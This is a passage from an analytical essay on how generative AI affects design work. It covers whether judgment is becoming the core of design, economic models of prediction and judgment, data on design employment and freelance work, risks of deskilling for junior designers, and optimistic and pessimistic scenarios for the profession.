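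These groups aren't strictly comparable, since the 2023 designers were speaking freely and the later ones were answering survey questions. The shift from all designers to most could be a real change of mind or a result of asking differently. Asking the same designers the same survey question every year would give much better evidence.

In 2023, a designer at a large company liked how AI helped with the fear of a blank page, but worried about becoming "more of an editor" in the long run and losing the ability to fill the page and to empathise with users. Most of the designers in Nielsen's summary now spend more time filtering AI output than making original work, which is roughly what this designer feared. But Designlab now expects taste, which an editor needs, to be one of the things that set teams apart.

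### Retreat or discovery

There are two ways to explain this change. The first is that designers are retreating, defining the human part of the job as whatever machines can't do yet and redefining it when the machines improve. Computer scientists have long joked that a task stops counting as intelligence once a computer can do it, which they call the AI effect. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin borrowed the name for a related finding in their 2023 paper *The AI Effect*. In their experiments, people who had read about advances in AI rated qualities that seem distinctively human, such as morality and having relationships, as more essential to being human than people who hadn't.

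Human beings had not changed while those people were reading. If designers respond in the same way, their growing emphasis on taste and empathy could be a reaction to news about AI, and would be poor evidence that these were always the core of design. But the participants were judging what makes someone human, which is very different from judging what makes a good checkout page. Designers also have a practical reason to change their emphasis. If an airline can get twelve decent screens cheaply from software, it has little reason to pay a designer to draw another. It makes sense for designers to concentrate on what the software does badly, whether or not those skills are the core of design.

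The second explanation is that designers have learned something about their work. When screens were slow to draw, making and choosing were hard to tell apart, because drawing one layout meant deciding against the others. Now that tools produce layouts quickly, the two are separate steps. On this view, choosing was always the more important activity, and designers are only now able to see that.

The 2023 interviews give some support to the idea that designers discovered the importance of choosing, rather than inventing it after AI took over the drawing. Before the tools had made much difference, designers already said that people must check AI's work and make the final decision. One predicted that AI would produce many outputs and leave people the challenge of choosing among them, and another said that selecting and adjusting AI's results was already difficult. But the same designers insisted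 just as firmly that people must be the original creators, and that claim has weakened as more designers start from something AI has made.

The Japanese advertising designers look more like a case of retreat. When software took over judging whether an advertisement would work, some of them came to see their skill as lying in how it looked.

The two explanations predict different responses from designers once AI chooses well. If designers are retreating, they will concede choosing to AI too and say that it was never the point. Designers who work with a model like UX-1, which predicts the results of A/B tests, might start to say that clicks and sales never measured good design, and that what matters is the brand or the relationship with the client. Some of that would be true, but it would be suspicious if they began saying it just as the model arrived.

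If choosing really was the core of designers' work, they will keep doing it even when software does it tolerably well, and good designers will do it better than other people. Testing this would require beginners, experienced designers and an AI model to choose from the same screens. The testing specialists Dooskin studied showed no such skill, but they were choosing between finished pages, late in a project. The most important choice may come earlier, when the team decides whether the screen is for getting people home or for cutting phone calls, and none of these benchmarks measures that decision.

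Neither explanation applies to designers who reserve the final decision for people on principle, since they never claimed that AI would choose badly.

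## Does keeping the judgment protect designers' jobs and skills?

Designers who reserve certain decisions for people usually expect to keep earning a living from them. Economists have an argument for this. When production gets cheaper, people produce more, and somebody has to judge all of it, so judgment should become more valuable. But the argument holds only under certain conditions, and design work meets only some of them.

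### Why cheap production could make judgment more valuable

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb have been developing this argument for ten years. Digitopoly's *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (2016), an early version, uses the example of a doctor. Working out what is wrong with a patient is prediction, while discussing how the patient feels about a treatment's risks and side effects is judgment. As software gets better at diagnosis, the doctor's skill at predicting loses value. But diagnoses will also become cheaper and more frequent, and each one calls for a decision about what to do, so demand rises for judgment, which economists call a complement to prediction.

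The economists use "judgment" more narrowly than designers do. A designer who picks one of twelve rebooking screens is predicting which screen most passengers will get through, and also deciding how much it matters if a few families end up on separate planes. The economists would call only the decision about families judgment. UX-1, the model trained on browsing records, already makes predictions like the one about passengers. So the argument suggests higher pay for people who know what a good outcome is, but not for people who are good at guessing what users will click.

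Even for judgment in this narrow sense, the result isn't guaranteed. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, found that prediction and judgment are complements only as long as judging isn't too difficult. Judging means working out what each possible outcome would be worth, which takes thought. When there are very many possible outcomes, the effect of better prediction depends heavily on whether it lets a company automate the decision. An airline that ranks its priorities once and has software pick every screen accordingly needs some judgment at the start and very little afterwards.

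Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, distinguish two kinds of judgment. Opportunity judgment is the ability to spot something worth improving, and payoff judgment is the ability to choose the right action once the situation is clear. Their model describes a worker who improves a product in rounds. In each round the worker spots a possible improvement with probability γ, and each improvement is worth M after costs. The work ends when the worker sees nothing more to improve. The expected value of the whole process is:

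V = γM / (1 − γ)

Suppose one designer spots the next improvement 80% of the time and another does so 90% of the time, and each stops at the first miss. If each improvement is worth $100, the first designer adds $400 to a project on average and the second adds $900. A tool that doubles the value of each improvement, without changing either designer's skill, raises these figures to $800 and $1,800. The better designer's lead doubles from $500 to $1,000.

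This example assumes that the tool has no effect on γ. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that a tool might improve people's opportunity judgment, and that generative AI provides some of both kinds of help. A tool like Google's Stitch, which critiques a screen as well as drawing it, is an attempt at this. If it brought both designers up to 90%, each would add $1,800 and the better designer's lead would disappear.

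Payoff judgment has a different weakness. It doesn't gain value if people respond to the tool by cutting their own effort so much that the result gets worse. Some of the Japanese advertising designers stopped working on an ad once the software gave it a winning score, which could lead to worse ads.

Who benefits also depends on what separates good workers from average ones. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, discuss a study of call centre staff in which AI raised productivity by 14% on average and by 34% among novices and less skilled workers. Experienced staff gained very little, because their advantage had been knowing the best reply, which the AI now gave everyone. Agrawal and colleagues expect the gap between good and average workers to widen where judgment is what separates them. By this logic, AI will remove the advantage of designers who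 draw quickly and neatly and increase the advantage of those who are good at deciding what to draw.

The second designer's pay could rise a good deal. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model jobs whose tasks depend on one another. They find that workers' income can rise when machines take over some tasks, because the workers can concentrate on the remaining bottleneck, which now limits a larger output.

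### Ten hours of design work

Companies may need fewer designers even if judgment becomes more valuable. Suppose a project takes a designer 10 hours, 7 for production and 3 for judgment, and AI cuts the production time by 80%, to 1.4 hours. The project now takes 4.4 hours. Judgment becomes a larger part of the job, as designers said it would, rising from 30% to 68% of the time. But designers will have as many hours of work as before only if clients order about 2.3 times as many projects (10 / 4.4).

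At an unchanged hourly rate, this amounts to asking whether clients will keep spending as much on designers. At $100 an hour, $10,000 used to pay for ten projects and now pays for almost 23. If clients order 20 projects, twice as many as before, designers still lose 12% of their hours.

Designers could also charge more. At $227 an hour, a project would still cost $1,000, and ten projects would bring in the same total as before for 44 hours of work. Four or five designers could then share the income that used to support ten. Judgment would be much more valuable, as the argument predicts, but more than half of the designers would have no work.

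The result changes a lot with who does the judging and how much of it there is:

| Case | Designer's production | Designer's judgment | Total hours | Growth in projects needed to keep total hours constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 7 | 3 | 10 | |
| AI cuts production by 80% | 1.4 | 3 | 4.4 | 2.3 times |
| Same cut, and extra versions double the judging | 1.4 | 6 | 7.4 | 1.4 times |
| Same cut, and a manager takes over two hours of judging | 1.4 | 1 | 2.4 | 4.2 times |
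| Same cut, and the client does all the judging | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 | 7.1 times |

If judging took 8.6 hours per project, nearly three times as long as before, designers would work the same hours even without any growth in demand. The designers in the survey that Nielsen summarised already seem to be spending more time on judging, but clients have to be willing to pay for the extra judging.

Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, shows what happens if nobody hires more people to judge. The paper distinguishes execution, which produces a first version, from evaluation, which decides whether it is good enough. Let m be the share of checking that software can do at any volume. The share of all output that gets checked is then:

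share checked = m + (1 − m) × (people's checking capacity / checking needed from people)

In Gan's example, software can do 20% of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, so 60% of the output gets checked (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5). If AI doubles the output and the number of checkers stays the same, the share falls to 40%. A company can respond by hiring more evaluators or by releasing more unchecked work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that cost pressure pushes companies towards releasing unchecked work. This seems likely for most screens, because a mediocre settings page rarely costs a company enough to justify paying a reviewer. The case for paying one is stronger for a rebooking form used by thousands of stranded passengers.

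Companies could also have software do the evaluating. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), named after an AI model sold for scoring, checking and sorting, suggests that once evaluation becomes cheap, companies may evaluate far more often and in finer detail, provided there is enough unmet demand and other costs stay low. It also warns that more evaluation may not bring a proportionate increase in independent evidence. Dooskin's AI judges agreed with one another much more than with the results of real tests, so ten such judges give a company little more information than one. A person whose mistakes differ from the software's would still be useful, but perhaps only for a few hours a month.

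Some clients already do the whole job themselves. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) reports that several creative professionals were making fewer social media items because clients now generated their own and accepted adequate work. Demand remained steady for expensive work such as commercial advertisements. Adobe calls this "redistribution rather than replacement" and, because it sells design software, has an interest in doing so. But the professionals' accounts sound plausible and don't especially support its argument.

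### Employment, hiring and freelance work

The number of graphic designers employed in the US fell by 7.7% in a year, from 214,260 in May 2024 to 197,830 in May 2025, according to official statistics compiled in Adobe's *The economic state of creative professions* (2026). Their median pay rose by 2.7%, about as fast as prices. The count leaves out self-employed designers, so some of the missing designers may now be freelancing.

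Median pay for web and digital interface designers, the category closest to UX, was $104,000 in May 2025. After inflation, it had risen 17.8% in ten years, while graphic designers' median pay had fallen 1.2%. But most of that decade came before generative tools, and the 2015 figure for interface designers is for web developers, because the official categories changed.

Official forecasts are of limited help. The projections in the same compilation show graphic design employment growing by 2.1% between 2024 and 2034, and interface design employment by 7%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), published in August, says that generative AI may limit demand for some jobs in arts and design. The Bureau also warns that its method assumes technology will advance at its historical pace and would give poor results if progress were much faster. AI progress in 2026 largely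 fits that description.

Hiring seems to have recovered a little. Adobe counted about 10,500 US job postings for creative professionals in September 2025 and 11,300 in April 2026, an increase of 8%. However, the first count came from job sites such as Indeed and the second from the data company Revelio Labs, so the change of source may explain the difference. It may also explain why the share of postings that listed AI skills rose from 10% to 15%. Mediabistro's *The design job market is healing kind of* also uses Revelio Labs data, and describes design openings as modestly above the previous year's lows but far below their peak after the pandemic. Companies hired heavily during that boom and then laid people off, so AI doesn't explain all of the decline from the peak.

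Freelance work may respond to AI faster, because a client can stop ordering logos without dismissing anyone. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, measured how each type of work's share of job posts on Upwork changed between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026:

| Type of work | Share of Upwork posts, first half of 2026 | Change in a year, in percentage points |
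|---|---|---|
| Video and animation | 9.98% | +1.38 |
| Product design | 0.61% | +0.10 |
| 3D modelling and CAD (computer-aided design) | 1.34% | +0.04 |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.47% | −0.14 |
| Art and illustration | 1.10% | −0.14 |
| Web and mobile design | 5.16% | −0.68 |

Web and mobile design, which includes much of the interface work, lost about an eighth of its share of job posts. A category's share can fall even while its number of posts rises, and mobile app development alone gained 2.27 points, which lowered the combined share of the other categories. Clients don't seem to have moved this work into ChatGPT, since web and mobile design accounted for only 0.15% of the ChatGPT conversations in the study. They could have moved it to tools the study didn't cover, such as Stitch and Claude Design.

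Fixed-price projects in AI-related posts had budgets about 52% higher than those in other posts in the same category and month. AI-related posts also asked for slightly more tasks, and for more unusual combinations of them, which suits a designer who can take a project from idea to finished product. But the largest group of tasks in these posts was building chatbots and machine-learning models, so the higher budgets may have little to do with design. The study comes from OpenAI and Upwork, which both profit if AI creates better freelance jobs.

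Earlier studies found clearer losses. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites one that estimated a 17% fall in job posts for image creation after image generators appeared. Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, cites research in which experienced, top-rated freelancers in exposed occupations lost as much work and income as everyone else, and perhaps more. This fits poorly with the idea that good judgment will keep its market value, unless clients hire top-rated illustrators for skills other than judgment.

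*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers. Of the 11 who worked in design and media, 10 used AI and 7 said it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for people. One graphic designer said a logo used to take three to five days, but AI could now make one in 15 minutes at most.

Designers' expectations are mixed. In Nielsen Norman Group's October 2026 survey, 65% of practitioners expected their role to remain important or grow, but researchers and designers felt significantly less secure in their jobs than product managers did. The economists' model may explain this difference. When tools make implementation skill less important, who decides what to do can change, and in many companies product managers already set the priorities. They may have less to lose if judgment turns out to be the valuable part of the work, because employers already see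 it as their job.

### Where the next judges would learn

Designers who keep the judgment could still lose the ability to exercise it. Shukla and colleagues apply Lisanne Bainbridge's account of automated industrial plants to design. Companies automate a process because machines do it better than people, and then ask people to check the machines. These people get worse at the work because they no longer do it, or they never learn it, but they still have to step in when something unexpected happens. Reliable automation also makes them less watchful and can hide the decline in their skills. In one case Shukla and colleagues cite, a flight crew used to automatic settings didn't notice that their plane was 70 miles off course.

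Lost skill is easier to make up for in design than in flying, because nobody has to take over a rebooking screen within seconds. A designer can take a day to think, or ask a colleague. But a design team can release a confusing screen and never find out, because the passengers who gave up on it don't write in, whereas anyone could confirm the crew's mistake from a map.

Gan offers a simple model of the concern about practice. People learn to evaluate work by producing it and seeing what goes wrong, so a designer's skill next year is what they retain from this year plus what they gain from practice. If a designer keeps 90% of their skill each year and a full year of production work adds 10 points, their skill eventually settles at 100. If AI takes over 80% of the production and the gain from practice falls in proportion, it settles at 20. An experienced designer who starts at 100 would hardly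 notice at first, with 92 points left after a year. A beginner would have 8 points after five years, instead of the 41 they would have with a full load of production work.

These numbers are invented, and they assume, probably too pessimistically, that people learn nothing from judging AI's work. A junior might learn more from going through forty generated screens with a senior designer who explains why each one fails than from drawing four. A junior who approves the forty alone probably won't, because nobody points out the mistakes. So a lot depends on whether companies still pay senior designers to teach. Each company has a reason not to, because it can hire people trained elsewhere until there are too few of them. Gan expects a shortage of good evaluators to appear only when the juniors not being hired today would have become senior, and notes that nobody has tested this prediction.

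Some evidence suggests that firms are already employing fewer juniors, though it isn't specific to design. One study that Gan cites found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations after late 2022. Another found that junior employment fell by about 9%, relative to other firms, at companies that had advertised for people to integrate generative AI, mainly because those companies slowed their hiring. However, a third study found that the link between AI exposure and hiring is much weaker once researchers account for how easily people can do the job from home. Gan's own results also give reason for caution. Office occupations that involve a lot of execution have grown more slowly since 2012, but that trend didn't change after 2022. Gan also found no effect on employment among young workers, although the test couldn't measure hiring.

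The UX practitioners in Cha and colleagues' workshops weighed the time AI saved against their own skill development, and earlier work reviewed by Shukla and colleagues records a fear that junior designers in particular will lose essential skills. The risk is greater for freelancers, because they learn mainly through paid work. Rajpal argues that clients increasingly generate a first version themselves and hire a freelancer to correct it, for less than they used to pay for original work. Translation agencies made a similar change earlier, paying translators a reduced rate to correct machine translations, even though finding errors in fluent text can be harder than translating from scratch. A freelancer who spends years on corrections gets little practice at original work, and may lose the correction work too once AI needs less of it. Rajpal's position paper draws on unfinished interviews,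 so it is better evidence of how deskilling might happen than of how often it does.

Beginners see AI differently. Adobe cites a survey of people training for creative careers, in which 77% called generative AI extremely or very important to their future work and more than half had no formal creative education. Adobe itself sees a risk that they will mistake skill with AI for skill in the craft.

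Experiments give the worry some support. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024), 60 people sketched design ideas after seeing an example. Some could use an AI image generator, some an image search, and the rest had no help. Those with the generator stuck more closely to the example, a tendency researchers call design fixation. They also produced fewer, less varied and less original ideas than people without help. Image generators have improved since, but better pictures might hold people's attention even more firmly. One creative director interviewed by Adobe avoids the problem by having the team brainstorm before asking AI for ideas. If any of the AI's ideas match the team's, they start again.

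Shen and Tamkin (2026), two researchers working with Anthropic, tested learning more directly in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a test afterwards without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. People who had asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who had it do the work. The study tested programmers rather than designers, and a one-day experiment can't show what happens over a career. A design company with enough beginners could run a better test by having half of them draw their own first versions for a year while the others start from AI versions. It could then ask both groups to find faults planted in designs and pick the winners of past A/B tests.

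### The bull case and the bear case

In July 2026, Andy Budd, a design founder who became an investor and coach, set out an optimistic and a pessimistic future for digital designers in *The Bull And Bear Case For Digital Design* (Budd, 2026). In the optimistic one, designers need less permission. Many have spent years spotting faults they couldn't fix because engineers had no time or the product manager had already chosen a solution. With AI, a designer who notices a confusing refund message can rewrite, test and release it. Good designers start to resemble product leaders, who understand the business as well as the interface. Even in this future, Budd expects some designers to lose their jobs and those who remain to have more direct influence.

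In the pessimistic case, more freedom exposes designers who were good at criticising but have never had to make a better alternative work, and it also helps everyone else. A product manager who can generate a decent screen may stop asking a designer, and many companies, in Budd's view, can't tell great design from "plausible design", which looks coherent in a meeting and mostly works. The remaining designers would look after the design system, tidy screens that others had already decided on and help with important launches. Budd thinks large technology companies might cut half of their design jobs or more. Budd (2026) had already argued in March that AI wasn't the only cause, because design systems had industrialised the work and decision-making power had moved elsewhere.

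Both cases predict fewer designers, so falling employment can't show which is right. Pay and authority are better evidence. In the bull case, the remaining designers should earn noticeably more and start more of the changes that reach users. In the bear case, their pay should stagnate while other people release more screens without them. The evidence so far is mixed. Half of the designers in Designer Fund's survey had released AI-generated code in a working product, which fits the bull case, but designers' greater insecurity compared with product managers fits the bear case. The fall in graphic design jobs with flat real pay also seems to fit the bear case better, although one year is too short to be sure, and Budd was writing about digital products.

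The claim about plausible design needs a different kind of evidence. The airline could release some screens that product managers made with AI and others that designers made with the same tools, then compare how many passengers rebook without help and how many later complain. Better results from the designers' screens would give the airline a measurable reason to keep paying for their judgment, while equal results would mean plausible design was good enough for that job. Budd fears that the designers' screens would do better but the company would never run the comparison.
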